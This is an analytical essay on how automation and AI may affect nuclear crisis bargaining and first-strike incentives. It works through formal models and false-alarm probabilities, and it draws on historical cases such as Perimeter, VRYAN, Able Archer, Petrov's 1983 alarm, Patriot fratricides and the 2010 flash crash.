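Some of the danger in a crisis comes from events that no leader ordered. Dixit and colleagues relay an account from the Cuban crisis in which a Soviet submarine had surfaced at night near American ships, and American aircraft dropped flares to light their photographs. The submarine's captain thought he was under attack and ordered his crew to dive and prepare a nuclear torpedo, which the Americans did not know was on board. Another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, was still outside because a signalman with a searchlight had got stuck in the conning tower ahead of him, so he saw an American destroyer signal an apology. The captain then cancelled the order.

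Let b be the risk of disaster that a side runs just by staying in the crisis, before anyone deliberately raises the risk. Automation can increase b, for instance through false alarms. If a side will accept at most a 5% risk and b is 3%, it can add only about 2% of its own. If b is above 5%, it should concede at once, even if it is sure that the rival is about to give up.

This applies only to risk that a side can escape by conceding. If a warning system is as likely to fail on a quiet day as in a crisis, it is equally dangerous whether or not the leader concedes, so it should not affect the decision. The risk that matters for bargaining is the added danger from errors when forces are on alert and each side expects the worst.

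A side can also be wrong about b. Suppose it believes that b is 1% when it is really 6%. It ought to leave immediately, but it stays because it thinks it has room to add another 4%. If it uses all of that room, the true risk is close to 10%. Even if the rival is certain to yield in the end, the side's average score is then about −0.96, an expected loss almost as large as the prize.

Something like this happened during the Cuban missile crisis in 1962. Daniel Ellsberg, a junior member of an American working group, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, since American forces were so superior that Khrushchev seemed bound to back down. Kennedy reportedly thought it was 20% on the day the blockade began. Ellsberg was astonished by senior officials' higher estimates, but later decided they had been right. He and his colleagues had not known how far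 the leaders were losing control.

Underestimating the risk can be an advantage in bargaining, though. The side that mistakes a 6% risk for a 1% one behaves as if its limit were almost 10%, so it will outlast a better-informed rival whose true limit is 8%. If both sides make the same mistake, neither gains an advantage, and both run a risk they would have refused had they known its true size.

Better machines would help less than one might expect. If engineers cut b from 3% to 1%, a side with a 5% limit can add about 4% of its own risk instead of 2%, and may run the same total risk as before. Powell similarly argues that missile defences, unless they were extremely good, would probably raise the risk of nuclear weapons striking the United States, because American leaders would press harder in a crisis. He notes that leaders would not have to be overconfident in the defences to do this. A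 safer warning system could also lead them to press harder, even if they understood it perfectly.

### Johnson's case against algorithmic brinkmanship

Johnson rests his claim that the added risk outweighs any bargaining gain mostly on psychology. People managing a crisis suffer from an illusion of control, in which they overrate their ability to steer events and underrate the role of luck. Johnson expects AI to worsen both this illusion and leaders' habit of seeing rivals as more centralised than they are. He argues that people defer to machines that seem fast and scientific, and that a crisis run at machine speed leaves little time for subtle signals. A state often has to show both that it is resolved and that it is holding its fire for now, which is already difficult without software in between.

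Johnson grants that AI could also help by sorting information and taking some of the strain off tired people. He describes his arguments as mostly deductive because there is little evidence about nuclear escalation. In a later part of this work, *Revisiting the stability-instability paradox in AI-enabled warfare*, he uses fictional scenarios in which AI-enabled weapons turn a small clash between the United States and China in the Taiwan Strait into an unintended nuclear exchange. Such scenarios can show how a war might start but not how likely it is.

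The tolerance rule does not by itself support his conclusion. Suppose A's limit is 5%, B's is 2%, and both know that b is 3%. B leaves at once, and A wins without adding any risk. Machine-made danger has helped A, just as the danger at sea helped Kennedy. For the danger to outweigh the gain, b must be above A's limit, or A must think b is smaller than it is. Leaders who knew that b was above their limits would get out, so the argument depends mainly on their not knowing. The illusion of control would explain why they don't know. That seems plausible to me for b in particular, because a leader can observe his own deliberate steps, but nobody has seen enough nuclear crises to measure how often software fails in them.

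The point about centralised rivals needs a different assumption. Suppose one of B's drones fires by mistake and A thinks B's government ordered it. In a model like Powell's, A should conclude that B is more resolute than it had thought, which is a reason for A to back down. The mistake makes the crisis worse only if it also changes what A wants, for example by making A's leader too angry or humiliated to yield. Johnson stresses revenge, anger and status, which increase the loss from conceding in the formula for the limit. If that loss rises from zero to the value of the prize, a 5% limit becomes 10%.

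His counterpoint is that stepping back may be less humiliating when neither side controls the danger. This changes the same term in the opposite direction. A smaller loss of face made hardly any difference in the single-choice table, but here it can halve the limit, from 10% back to 5%, and so end the crisis much sooner. The argument assumes that other people see the danger as nobody's doing. A leader who backs down because of a malfunction on both sides may be able to explain that at home. If the dangerous machine belongs to the rival, who chose to switch it on, backing down will probably look like giving in to the rival.

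Both effects could be real. If leaders can see how dangerous the machines are, a large b and an easier retreat both encourage them to settle early. If they can't, they won't look for a way out, so the easier retreat will help them little.

### Automated launch in a formal model of war

Schram's 2025 article presents a formal model that explicitly accounts for automation. Schram uses n for the rate at which a conventional war turns into an unintended nuclear one, and says that n is higher when launch decisions are more automated. Factors such as larger arsenals and the use of tactical nuclear weapons also raise n, so the model is not specifically about AI.

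The defender moves first and chooses how strong its conventional forces will be. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender decides whether to fight or give in. A war between well-matched armies lasts longest, so it is the most likely to turn nuclear. In one of Schram's numerical illustrations, an even war has about a 9% chance of ending in a nuclear exchange, compared with about 3.5% if the defender has a 90% chance of winning.

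Doubling n in the same illustration, as a state might by automating its launch decisions, raises the 9% to about 17%. It also affects whether there is a war at all. The defender now needs about a 65% chance of winning before it will fight, up from 50%, to make up for the greater nuclear danger. The challenger becomes easier to deter.

Which of these effects matters more depends on how much the two sides care about the prize. When both care a great deal, Schram finds that a higher n lets the defender deter with smaller forces, since the main obstacle was the challenger's willingness to fight. When neither cares very much, the main doubt is whether the defender will fight, and a higher n increases that doubt. The defender then has to buy more conventional forces or let the challenger have the prize. A state that automated its launch decisions to protect a distant ally cheaply might therefore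 need a larger army.

Across all disputes, a higher n makes conventional war less likely, which Schram counts as support for the view that nuclear weapons have kept the peace between great powers. But each war that does break out is more likely to turn nuclear. The model does not show in general whether having fewer but more dangerous wars is an improvement.

In this model, faster weapons could make a war safer by shortening it. If automation made armies fight twice as fast and left n unchanged, the chance of a nuclear exchange would fall. If n also doubled, that chance would stay the same, for much the same reason that pace cancelled out in the war of attrition. But Schram treats n as fixed and known to both sides, and it applies only once a war has begun. He notes that the model does not cover the Cuban missile crisis, where the danger arose without fighting between the two armies. He also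 leaves for later research the possibility that fast decisions themselves make escalation more likely.

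## Faster responses and the incentive to strike first

A driver in Chicken who becomes sure that the other car will keep going does best to swerve. But a state whose missiles would not survive a surprise attack may do best to attack first if it becomes sure that its rival is about to attack. Speed matters mainly in the second case, because it affects how much a side gains by striking first and how long it has to find out whether the other side is really about to attack.

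In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) set out to model the problem for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In the version that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

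### The first-strike threshold

Suppose a state would lose F in a nuclear war if it struck first, S if its rival did, and nothing if neither struck. In the table below, F is 80 and S is 100. For simplicity, a side that strikes loses 80 whether or not the other side strikes at the same time.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −100, −80 |
| **A strikes** | −80, −100 | −80, −80 |

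If A thinks B will strike with probability q, A loses an average of qS by waiting and F by striking. A should therefore strike when q is above F/S, which is 80% here, so a leader would have to be fairly sure that an attack was coming. If faster weapons let an attacker destroy more of the other side's missiles on the ground, and F falls to 50 as a result, the threshold falls to 50%. A leader who thinks an attack is slightly more likely than not should then strike.

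Like Chicken, this game has two equilibria, but in each of them both sides do the same thing, either waiting or striking. In Chicken, a state that looks sure to stand firm makes its rival yield, but in this game a state that looks likely to strike gives its rival a reason to strike sooner. A machine built to win at Chicken could therefore start a war here if the rival can't tell a machine that will never back down from one that is about to fire.

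The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, derive both Chicken and a contest driven by fear from one model of bargaining over territory. When war would be very damaging, their contest works like Chicken, and states become aggressive because they are not afraid enough. They note that this assumes a side can always avoid war by making no challenge and conceding if the other side makes one. If the players feared surprise attacks that led straight to war, the contest could instead be driven by fear when war would be very damaging and going first brought a large advantage. A crisis over an island could start as Chicken, while yielding is safe, and become a contest driven by fear once a leader suspects that yielding would not prevent a missile attack.

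When neither side can destroy the other's means of retaliation, striking first saves very little, so a side would have to be close to 100% sure of an attack before striking first made sense. Schelling writes, in passages of *Arms and Influence* reprinted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), that both sides can then follow the rule "When in doubt, wait." He thought the worst situation was one in which each side expects to win if it is quick and lose if it is slow. In 1914, for example, railways could bring an army to the frontier in days, and a country preparing to defend itself looked just like one preparing to attack.

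Secure forces also reduce the temptation to attack a rival who poses no immediate threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper mainly about the race to build advanced AI, gives a formula for when such an attack is worthwhile. If a first strike has a probability π of disarming the enemy and failure brings a loss of D, the gain from success must exceed (1 − π)D/π, ignoring the resources needed to prepare the strike. With D at 100 and a 1% chance of success, the gain must exceed 9,900. If faster weapons raised the chance to 10%, the gain would only have to exceed 900.

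A state can also use speed to protect its forces. If its sensors detect an attack early enough, it can launch its missiles before the enemy's arrive, which makes a first strike less attractive to the enemy. But when a warning is doubtful, a state that relies on quick reactions must either launch and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose its missiles. Schelling preferred forces that could survive an attack without any warning, such as submarines, although he noted that they compete with warning systems for money. A state with such forces has time to check an alarm, and a rival who knows this has less reason to be nervous.

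### How fear can feed on itself

Schelling found that between two calculating players who know the basic risks, each side's fear of the other's fear does not build up into an attack. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. A side should then attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 50%.

If each side has a 20% chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, both choose to wait, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If one side's chance is 80%, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, chooses to attack too. Fear doesn't change either side's choice until the chance of an irrational or accidental attack by one side passes a threshold, and then war is certain.

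Fear does build up if the men on the stairs are nervous. The more frightened one man is, the more likely he is to shoot, which frightens the other. Schelling saw that warning systems could have the same effect even if everybody stayed calm. A warning system can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. Officers who expect an attack will accept weaker evidence of one, so they will miss fewer bombers but raise more false alarms. The other side then has more reason to fear a mistaken attack, so it also accepts weaker evidence.

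Suppose each side begins with a 1% chance of attacking by mistake. Each round, both sides reset this chance to 1% plus half of the other's latest figure. Both chances settle at 2%. If each side instead resets to 1% plus 1.1 times the other's figure, the chances keep rising, to about 5% after three rounds and 64% after twenty.

Officers who reviewed their settings once a day would need almost three weeks to complete twenty rounds, and somebody would probably notice what was happening. Software could complete them in minutes. Faster adjustment does no harm if each side adds only half of the other's figure, because the two sides still reach 2%, only sooner. The danger comes from reacting too strongly, and speed leaves less time to correct an overreaction.

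Both sides would be safer if they agreed to make their warning systems less sensitive. Schelling thought such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because much of the sensitivity lies in the rule for interpreting evidence, which outsiders can't see. Enforcement would be at least as hard with software, because its owner could change a setting after the inspectors left. Schelling suggested that a rich state might instead pay for improvements to its rival's warning system.

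### A little doubt on each side

Schelling's calculating players know how likely each side is to attack by mistake. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) models rivals who are less sure of each other. Each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of how much peace is worth, which the other cannot see, and attacks if that estimate falls below a cut-off.

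When a side's estimate is exactly at the cut-off, its rival's estimate is about as likely to be below the cut-off as above it. The chance that the rival attacks is therefore about 50%, however small the errors in the estimates are. Peace can last only if a side would still wait when its rival was equally likely to wait or attack.

In the table above, waiting would then lead to an average loss of 50, and striking would lead to a loss of F. If F is 80, peace is stable despite the doubt. If F is 50, the two losses are equal, and peace would no longer be stable if weapons became any faster. Without the doubt, both sides could keep the peace even if F were 10, because each could count on the other to wait.

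Chassang and Padro i Miquel state the condition for peace more generally. A side must lose more by attacking a peaceful rival than it saves by attacking at the same time as a hostile rival instead of waiting to be hit. Adding weapons can break this condition if they hurt the side that is attacked first much more than the attacker. The economists think guns may do this, whereas very destructive weapons such as nuclear ones keep the peace, because striking first makes little difference when destruction is complete. That reasoning assumes the victim can retaliate. Weapons fast enough to destroy its missiles before launch would give nuclear war some of the first-strike advantage that makes guns dangerous.

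The model shows when peace is fragile but does not predict how often leaders will attack. History gives some reason for calm. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites a 1995 article in which Reiter argued that preemptive wars almost never happen. No nuclear state has yet struck another out of fear, although the rivals with the largest arsenals have spent a great deal on forces that could survive an attack.

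### What one alarm means

Leaders have to estimate the chance of an attack partly from warning systems, which have given false alarms in real crises. Suppose the chance that an attack is under way is 1 in 100,000 before any alarm. A sensor detects 99% of attacks, and when there is no attack, it gives a false alarm 1 time in 10,000.

In ten million such occasions there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would detect 99 of them. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms. So 99 of roughly 1,100 alarms would be real, and the chance of attack after a single alarm is about 9%, far below a threshold of 80% or even 50%.

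A second sensor that is equally good and makes its mistakes independently would confirm 98 of the 99 detected attacks but, on average, only a tenth of one false alarm. It would therefore nearly settle whether a warning is real, because the chance of attack is 99.9% if the second sensor also sounds an alarm and about 0.1% if it does not.

In a crisis, leaders may think an attack much more likely even before any alarm. If they put the chance at 1 in 10,000, one alarm raises it to about 50%. If they put it at 1 in 1,000, one alarm from the same sensor raises it to 91%. With F at 80, they would need to start from about 1 in 2,500 for a single alarm to justify striking. With F at 50, about 1 in 10,000 would be enough. Faster weapons and a tense crisis each make it easier for one false alarm to start a war.

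If F is 50, one alarm means an even chance of attack, and a launch on warning also brings a loss of 50, then waiting and launching both bring an average loss of about 50. If the leaders have time to check the second sensor first, it confirms the attack about half the time, and they launch and lose 50. Otherwise they wait, with only a 1% chance of being hit, for an average loss of 1. A few minutes for a second check would therefore halve the expected loss, to about 25.

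Shared errors quickly reduce this benefit. In the first example, if 1% of the 1,000 false alarms had a cause that also fooled the second sensor, it would confirm ten of them, and two alarms would mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 99.9%. If half of the false alarms had a shared cause, two alarms would mean only a 16% chance. If all of them did, the second sensor would be useless and the chance would go back to 9%.

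Warning programs that use machine learning might make the same errors. There is no large collection of data on real nuclear attacks, as Horowitz (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, so engineers would have to train the programs on simulated ones. Two programs trained on the same simulations could easily misread the same unusual event. Horowitz and colleagues add that attackers can fool neural networks with specially made false data, and that this weakness was widespread in 2019. An enemy or third party who knew how to fool one warning program might therefore also fool its backup.

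### Risk per exchange and risk per hour

The false-alarm rate in this example was 1 in 10,000 "occasions", so how often false alarms happen depends on how long an occasion lasts. If it is a day, the sensor gives a false alarm about once in 27 years, and if it is a minute, about once a week. In a footnote, Schelling treated false alarms as a risk per unit of time and missed attacks as a risk per attack.

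Faster responses can also raise the risk of war before leaders have time to talk. Suppose each exchange, a move by one side and a reply by the other, has a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war, and leaders need two hours to arrange a conversation. If their officers manage one exchange an hour, the risk before the leaders talk is about 6%. If machines make an exchange every twelve minutes, ten exchanges take place in that time and the risk is about 26%. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that shorter decision times may both cause more errors and make hotlines between leaders less useful.

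Other risks grow the longer a crisis lasts, even if the two sides make few moves. A plane may stray across a border, or a sensor may mistake something natural for a missile. If the risk of war is 3% an hour, a ten-hour crisis has a 26% chance of ending in war, compared with about 6% for one that leaders settle in two hours. Faster responses make such a crisis safer if they bring a settlement sooner.

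In the war of attrition described earlier, pace made no difference because each side could see the risk growing and could concede at any moment. Leaders can't do either if their machines have made several exchanges before the leaders hear about the first. Faster machines also wouldn't necessarily shorten the crisis, since people would still have to agree on terms and persuade their colleagues to accept them. The worst combination is a fast battle and a slow negotiation, because the crisis then contains more exchanges and lasts just as long.

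### Johnson's two wars over Taiwan

James Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) builds on Barry Posen's account of how conventional wars can turn nuclear by mistake. One state deploys weapons for its own defence, and its rival sees them as a threat to its own nuclear forces. The rival's countermeasures then look like unprovoked aggression to the first state. Johnson expects automation to shorten decision times, which he argues speeds up this cycle and leaves fewer chances to interrupt it.

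Dependence on computer networks adds a reason to strike early. If an army can't fight well without its network, an enemy gains a lot by attacking the network first. The army's commanders know this, so they have an incentive to use their weapons before they lose the means to direct them. Two states could therefore be quick to launch conventional attacks on each other even if their nuclear forces are secure.

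Johnson's later article connects this danger to the stability–instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1961. Scholars disagree about how the paradox works. On what Johnson calls the red-line reading, states can fight small wars fairly safely because fear of nuclear war limits escalation. On the brinkmanship reading, every small war carries some risk of nuclear war, and states use that risk to win concessions.

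Johnson favours the brinkmanship reading and thinks AI strengthens the case for it. He accepts that AI could improve early warning, but cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who thought better brakes would not make Chicken safer because drivers would go faster to be just as frightening. Powell's argument about missile defences rests on the same idea.

Johnson illustrates his argument with two invented wars. The first, a "flash war" in 2030, begins at 06:30 when a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Both the United States and China have rushed AI advisers into service without finishing the testing. At 07:20 the American system recommends a show of force, and five minutes later the White House approves an autonomous bomber flight over the strait. At 07:45 the Chinese system recommends a conventional strike on American forces in the Pacific, including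 those on Guam, and by 07:50 China's leaders have approved it. At 07:55 the American system recommends a limited nuclear response, and the exchange that follows kills millions of people.

People authorise the fighting at each stage, and neither country uses fully autonomous weapons. The Chinese leaders attack because they fear an American strike is about to disarm them, much as Schelling's householder might shoot the burglar. The American nuclear response is meant to make China stop, which is closer to brinkmanship.

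The story also has only three main military moves: the bomber flight, the Chinese attack and the nuclear response. At a risk of 3% each, they would have only about a 9% chance of causing disaster. War comes so quickly mainly because the advice is drastic and leaders accept it within minutes. Slower systems that gave the same advice might have led to the same war by evening, unless somebody used the extra hours to check the evidence or call the other side.

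In the second story, China invades Taiwan, and a group of Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers attack an American aircraft carrier on their own. The United States responds with a limited conventional strike on the naval base on Hainan that houses China's nuclear submarines. China takes this as an attempt to destroy its deterrent, attacks American bases in Japan and Guam, and detonates a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere off Hawaii.

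Automation starts the fight with the carrier, but the choice of target on Hainan does more to turn the war nuclear. A crewed bomber could have attacked the same base in a slow war with the same result. Posen described this danger during the Cold War, long before drones like these existed.

Johnson says the stories are meant to illustrate and test assumptions, and he warns that such stories can't be falsified and may be contrived. He also says they support the brinkmanship reading, but they can do so only in a limited sense because he chose their endings. If every step is believable, a story can counter the claim that a small war could never become nuclear, but it can't show that AI would make this happen more often.

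A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. If a war requires eight events in a row, and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about a 6% chance. But war might start in many other ways, so an unlikely story does not mean that war is unlikely. Such stories are probably most useful to planners looking for the step that would be easiest to prevent. In Johnson's first war, that might be the decision to use untested advisers, and in the second, the decision to bomb the submarine base.

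### Whether better warning can buy time

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has also worked on emerging weapons at the Pentagon, shares some of Johnson's concern. He argues that states may fear losing a conventional war so quickly that they would have no time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then prepare to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or authorize commanders in advance to launch. Because these policies would be a response to fear, a state could adopt them even if its rival's forces were slower than it believed.

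*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) repeats the warning that shorter crises could lead states to delegate launch decisions to AI, but also says that delegation could make those decisions more rational. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) lists hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones among the new weapons that leave less time to respond to a nuclear attack.

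Automation can also give leaders back some of that time. If a missile takes 15 minutes to arrive and officers need 10 minutes to identify it, leaders have 5 minutes to decide. Software that identified it in 2 minutes would leave them 13. Horowitz and colleagues (2019) expected many uses of automation in nuclear operations to have this kind of benefit if states used it properly. They also expected that fighting at machine speed and trusting machines too much would make unintended escalation more likely.

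Whether those extra 8 minutes make anyone safer depends on how leaders use them. Leaders could call the other side or wait for a second sensor, but they could also prepare to launch. A military planner could also treat the time as slack and design a faster launch procedure around it. Jervis's comparison with brakes applies here. The false-alarm example suggests that the minutes are most useful when leaders can check the warning against independent data.

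Operators also have to trust the software the right amount. Horowitz expects people to trust a new system too much at first and then, after accidents or disappointments, too little. They may judge it correctly only after long experience. Early on, an officer might accept a false alarm from the system. Later, an officer might ignore the system when it correctly identifies an alarm as false. Horowitz suggests that a little too much distrust could be a useful safeguard in missile warning.

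He is more doubtful than Johnson that armed forces would put unreliable software in such a dangerous place. Militaries want their systems to work, he argues, and leaders want to keep control over nuclear escalation, as Reiter found. Their war plans already allow for conventional defeat, so a fast defeat would not necessarily lead to nuclear war. Johnson's first story depends on both governments being less careful, because they deploy their systems before testing is complete for fear of falling behind each other.

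Horowitz also questions whether faster surveillance would make striking first much less dangerous for the attacker. To destroy mobile missiles, an attacker would have to track all of them at once across a large country, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved. Submarines are hard to follow with small underwater drones, which have limited power and communicate poorly. An attacker who missed even a few missiles could lose several cities, which would keep F close to S.

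Horowitz's main claim is that a state's confidence in its second-strike forces will determine how dangerously it automates. A state that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike can more easily justify the extra risk of a mistake, as is also true with a machine that only retaliates. He names North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as states that might be more tempted than most to automate.

Russia fits this pattern less well. It has a large nuclear arsenal, yet it has shown interest in uncrewed nuclear bombers and in Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Horowitz attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness compared with the United States, which makes it rely more on nuclear weapons. That explanation is reasonable, but it means confidence in second-strike forces isn't enough to predict what a state will do. He acknowledges that there isn't yet enough evidence to settle how AI affects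 nuclear stability.

If Horowitz is right, a state with secure forces can still endanger itself by making its rival less secure. Better tracking of a rival's submarines, for example, could lead that rival to automate its warning system or shorten its launch procedure. The first state would then face more false alarms from its rival's systems, and its own secure forces could do little to prevent them. An agreement to keep people in control of launch might help, but Horowitz expects the states least sure of their second-strike forces to be the least willing to sign.

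## Automated systems in service, their failures and the promises of human control

No government has said that a machine can launch its nuclear weapons on its own. The closest known system is Perimeter, nicknamed the Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 and Russia may still operate. Automated warning systems have been in use longer, and their failures show how people found each error and how much time they had to do so.

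### Perimeter step by step

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from retired Soviet officers and engineers, whose accounts differ in detail. In outline, the system worked in five steps.

1. In a crisis, leaders who feared losing touch with their forces could switch the system on. Otherwise it stayed dormant.
2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory: ground tremors, flashes of light and sudden changes in air pressure.
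3. If the sensors found such signs, the system checked whether any communication link to the General Staff still worked. If one did, and no further sign of attack came for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, the system shut down.
4. If the links were dead, authority to launch passed to duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the officers went ahead, command missiles took off and broadcast launch codes to the intercontinental missiles that had survived.

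Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes the sensors, the command missiles and a shift of three officers. The waiting time is one of the less certain details and comes from *Dead Hand System*, a page on the radio hobbyists' wiki HFUnderground.

Perimeter is not a fully automated launch system because of the officers in the bunker. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of it, called them a "human firewall" and said the system "wasn't fully automatic" in the ABC News article *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*. People disagree about what the officers would have done, and this has never been tested. Some think that soldiers drilled to follow orders would have released the missiles without hesitation, and others that they would have stopped to think.

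A launch by mistake would have required false signs of an explosion, dead communication links and willing officers, all while the system was switched on. A single nuclear weapon going off by accident near Moscow during a crisis could have produced most of these conditions at once, by triggering the sensors, cutting the links and convincing the officers that a war had begun.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, described it publicly in 1993, after the Soviet Union had dissolved, and in 2009 the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation still called a *Wired* article on it a "public unveiling". A system cannot make a rival yield if the rival does not know it exists, so Perimeter is poor evidence that states use automation to win at brinkmanship.

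Perimeter's builders seem to have had another purpose, which was to restrain Soviet leaders by guaranteeing that Moscow could hit back. Two Soviet veterans explained this to *Wired*, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who saw a doubtful warning could switch the system on and wait, which one of the veterans said would "cool down all these hotheads". Hoffman likewise told ABC News that the aim was to relieve the pressure on ageing leaders. Secrecy did not undermine this purpose, because the leaders Perimeter was supposed to restrain already knew about it.

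Perimeter may have influenced American nuclear policy. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, say that after the United States learned of the system, it used its nuclear doctrine to signal that it would not directly target the Soviet leadership. But American planners had another reason to spare the leaders, because they needed someone alive who could end the war. Lowther and McGiffin also cite Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, who said that Perimeter had been improved and still worked.

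### VRYAN and Able Archer

Perimeter would have acted only after explosions. By 1979 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had a computer model that was supposed to show leaders beforehand how likely an American attack was becoming. It was known as VRYAN, from the Russian words for a surprise nuclear missile attack. A 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes how the model worked.

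The model combined about 40,000 weighted facts about military, economic and political strength. Its score was Soviet power as a percentage of American power. The KGB regarded a score of 60 as safe. If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would warn the leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45.

VRYAN therefore showed a slow decline, and people had months to consider it. Its weakness was its data. From 1981 Moscow told its officers abroad to look for signs of war preparations, such as lights burning late in defence ministries. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues sent in alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. These reports then gave Moscow more reason to ask for others. A more accurate computer would not have helped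 much, because the errors were already in the data.

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise lasting several days in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on alert. Leonard Perroots, the American general in charge of air force intelligence in Europe, saw signs of the alert and advised against raising the alert level of Western forces. The exercise ended on schedule and the Soviet units stood down.

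The 1990 review concluded that the United States might unknowingly have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and that the officers in charge had acted on instinct. The historian Simon Miles has since argued, using records from the former Eastern bloc, that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during Able Archer. On either account, a general's choice not to answer one alert with another mattered most in November. He made it without knowing how worried Moscow was, and he had days to change his mind.

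### Three false alarms

Warning officers have had only minutes to judge whether an alarm was real. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at other command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that none had detected a launch, and called off the alarm after about six minutes.

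On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning headquarters in Colorado continuously sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a failed computer chip, worth less than a dollar, had begun replacing some of the zeros with twos. The numbers on the screens kept changing in ways that did not fit an attack, and the command's direct feeds from the sensors showed no missiles. The fault recurred on 6 June, while engineers were trying to find it.

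On 26 September 1983, a few weeks before Able Archer, Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from new early-warning satellites. Soon after midnight, the computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. An American missile would take around half an hour to arrive, and Petrov's superiors needed most of that time, so he had only a few minutes to assess the warning.

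He reported a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had detected nothing, although it was too early for them to have detected much. He later put his confidence at about fifty-fifty. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

Petrov's job was to tell his superiors what the warning meant, and he could not have launched anything himself. Even if he had called the warning real, they might well have waited for radar confirmation, so the popular story that one man prevented a war is somewhat oversimplified. His judgement still mattered, because a warning he had confirmed would have reached leaders who already feared an attack.

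In both American cases, the error had entered after the sensors, so officers could detect it by comparing the processed warning with the sensor data. Petrov's false warning came from the satellites themselves, so he had no such check until radar could detect missiles coming over the horizon. He relied on an idea of what a real attack would look like. A program could apply the same idea only if a designer had thought to include it, and a Soviet designer who expected an attack to begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership might have programmed it to treat a small launch as a real attack.

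### Faster failures outside the nuclear forces

In other settings, automated systems have failed too fast for people to correct them. The Patriot is an American air defence system that can identify and engage targets with little human help. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radar missile. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. The battery had no working link to the wider air picture and received no signal identifying the aircraft as friendly.

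Ten days later the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers readied without intending them to fire yet, but they were in an automatic mode and fired at once. The missiles killed the pilot of an American F/A-18. A person gave an order in both cases, but that did not prevent the mistake.

The Pentagon's Defense Science Board found that Patriot crews had trained to trust software built for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while friendly aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that Patriot units had millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a tiny error rate could be fatal. The imbalance is more extreme in nuclear warning, where sensors have operated for decades without a real attack to detect.

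The stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 shows how programs can jointly cause a failure even when each follows its instructions. An American fund wanted to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within the hour, as US regulators reported that September.

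This is the kind of loop that can arise between two warning systems that each react too strongly to the other. An automatic rule at the Chicago exchange broke the loop by halting trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then began to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

Nuclear forces are riskier than trading programs in some ways and safer in others. An exchange can pause trading for five seconds and cancel trades afterwards, but nobody can pause two rival armies or cancel a missile strike. On the other hand, the trading programs acted thousands of times a second without human approval of each trade, while nuclear forces make few moves and people approve the important ones. The Patriot is closer to the kind of automation that a crisis might involve, but each of its shootdowns killed a crew from an allied force that had no wish to retaliate. The same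 error would have been much more dangerous if the aircraft had been Russian.

### What the record leaves out

NTI's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) reports "dozens of close calls" since 1945, none of which led to an accidental, unauthorised or mistaken launch. This record is not enough to show that people reliably catch the errors.

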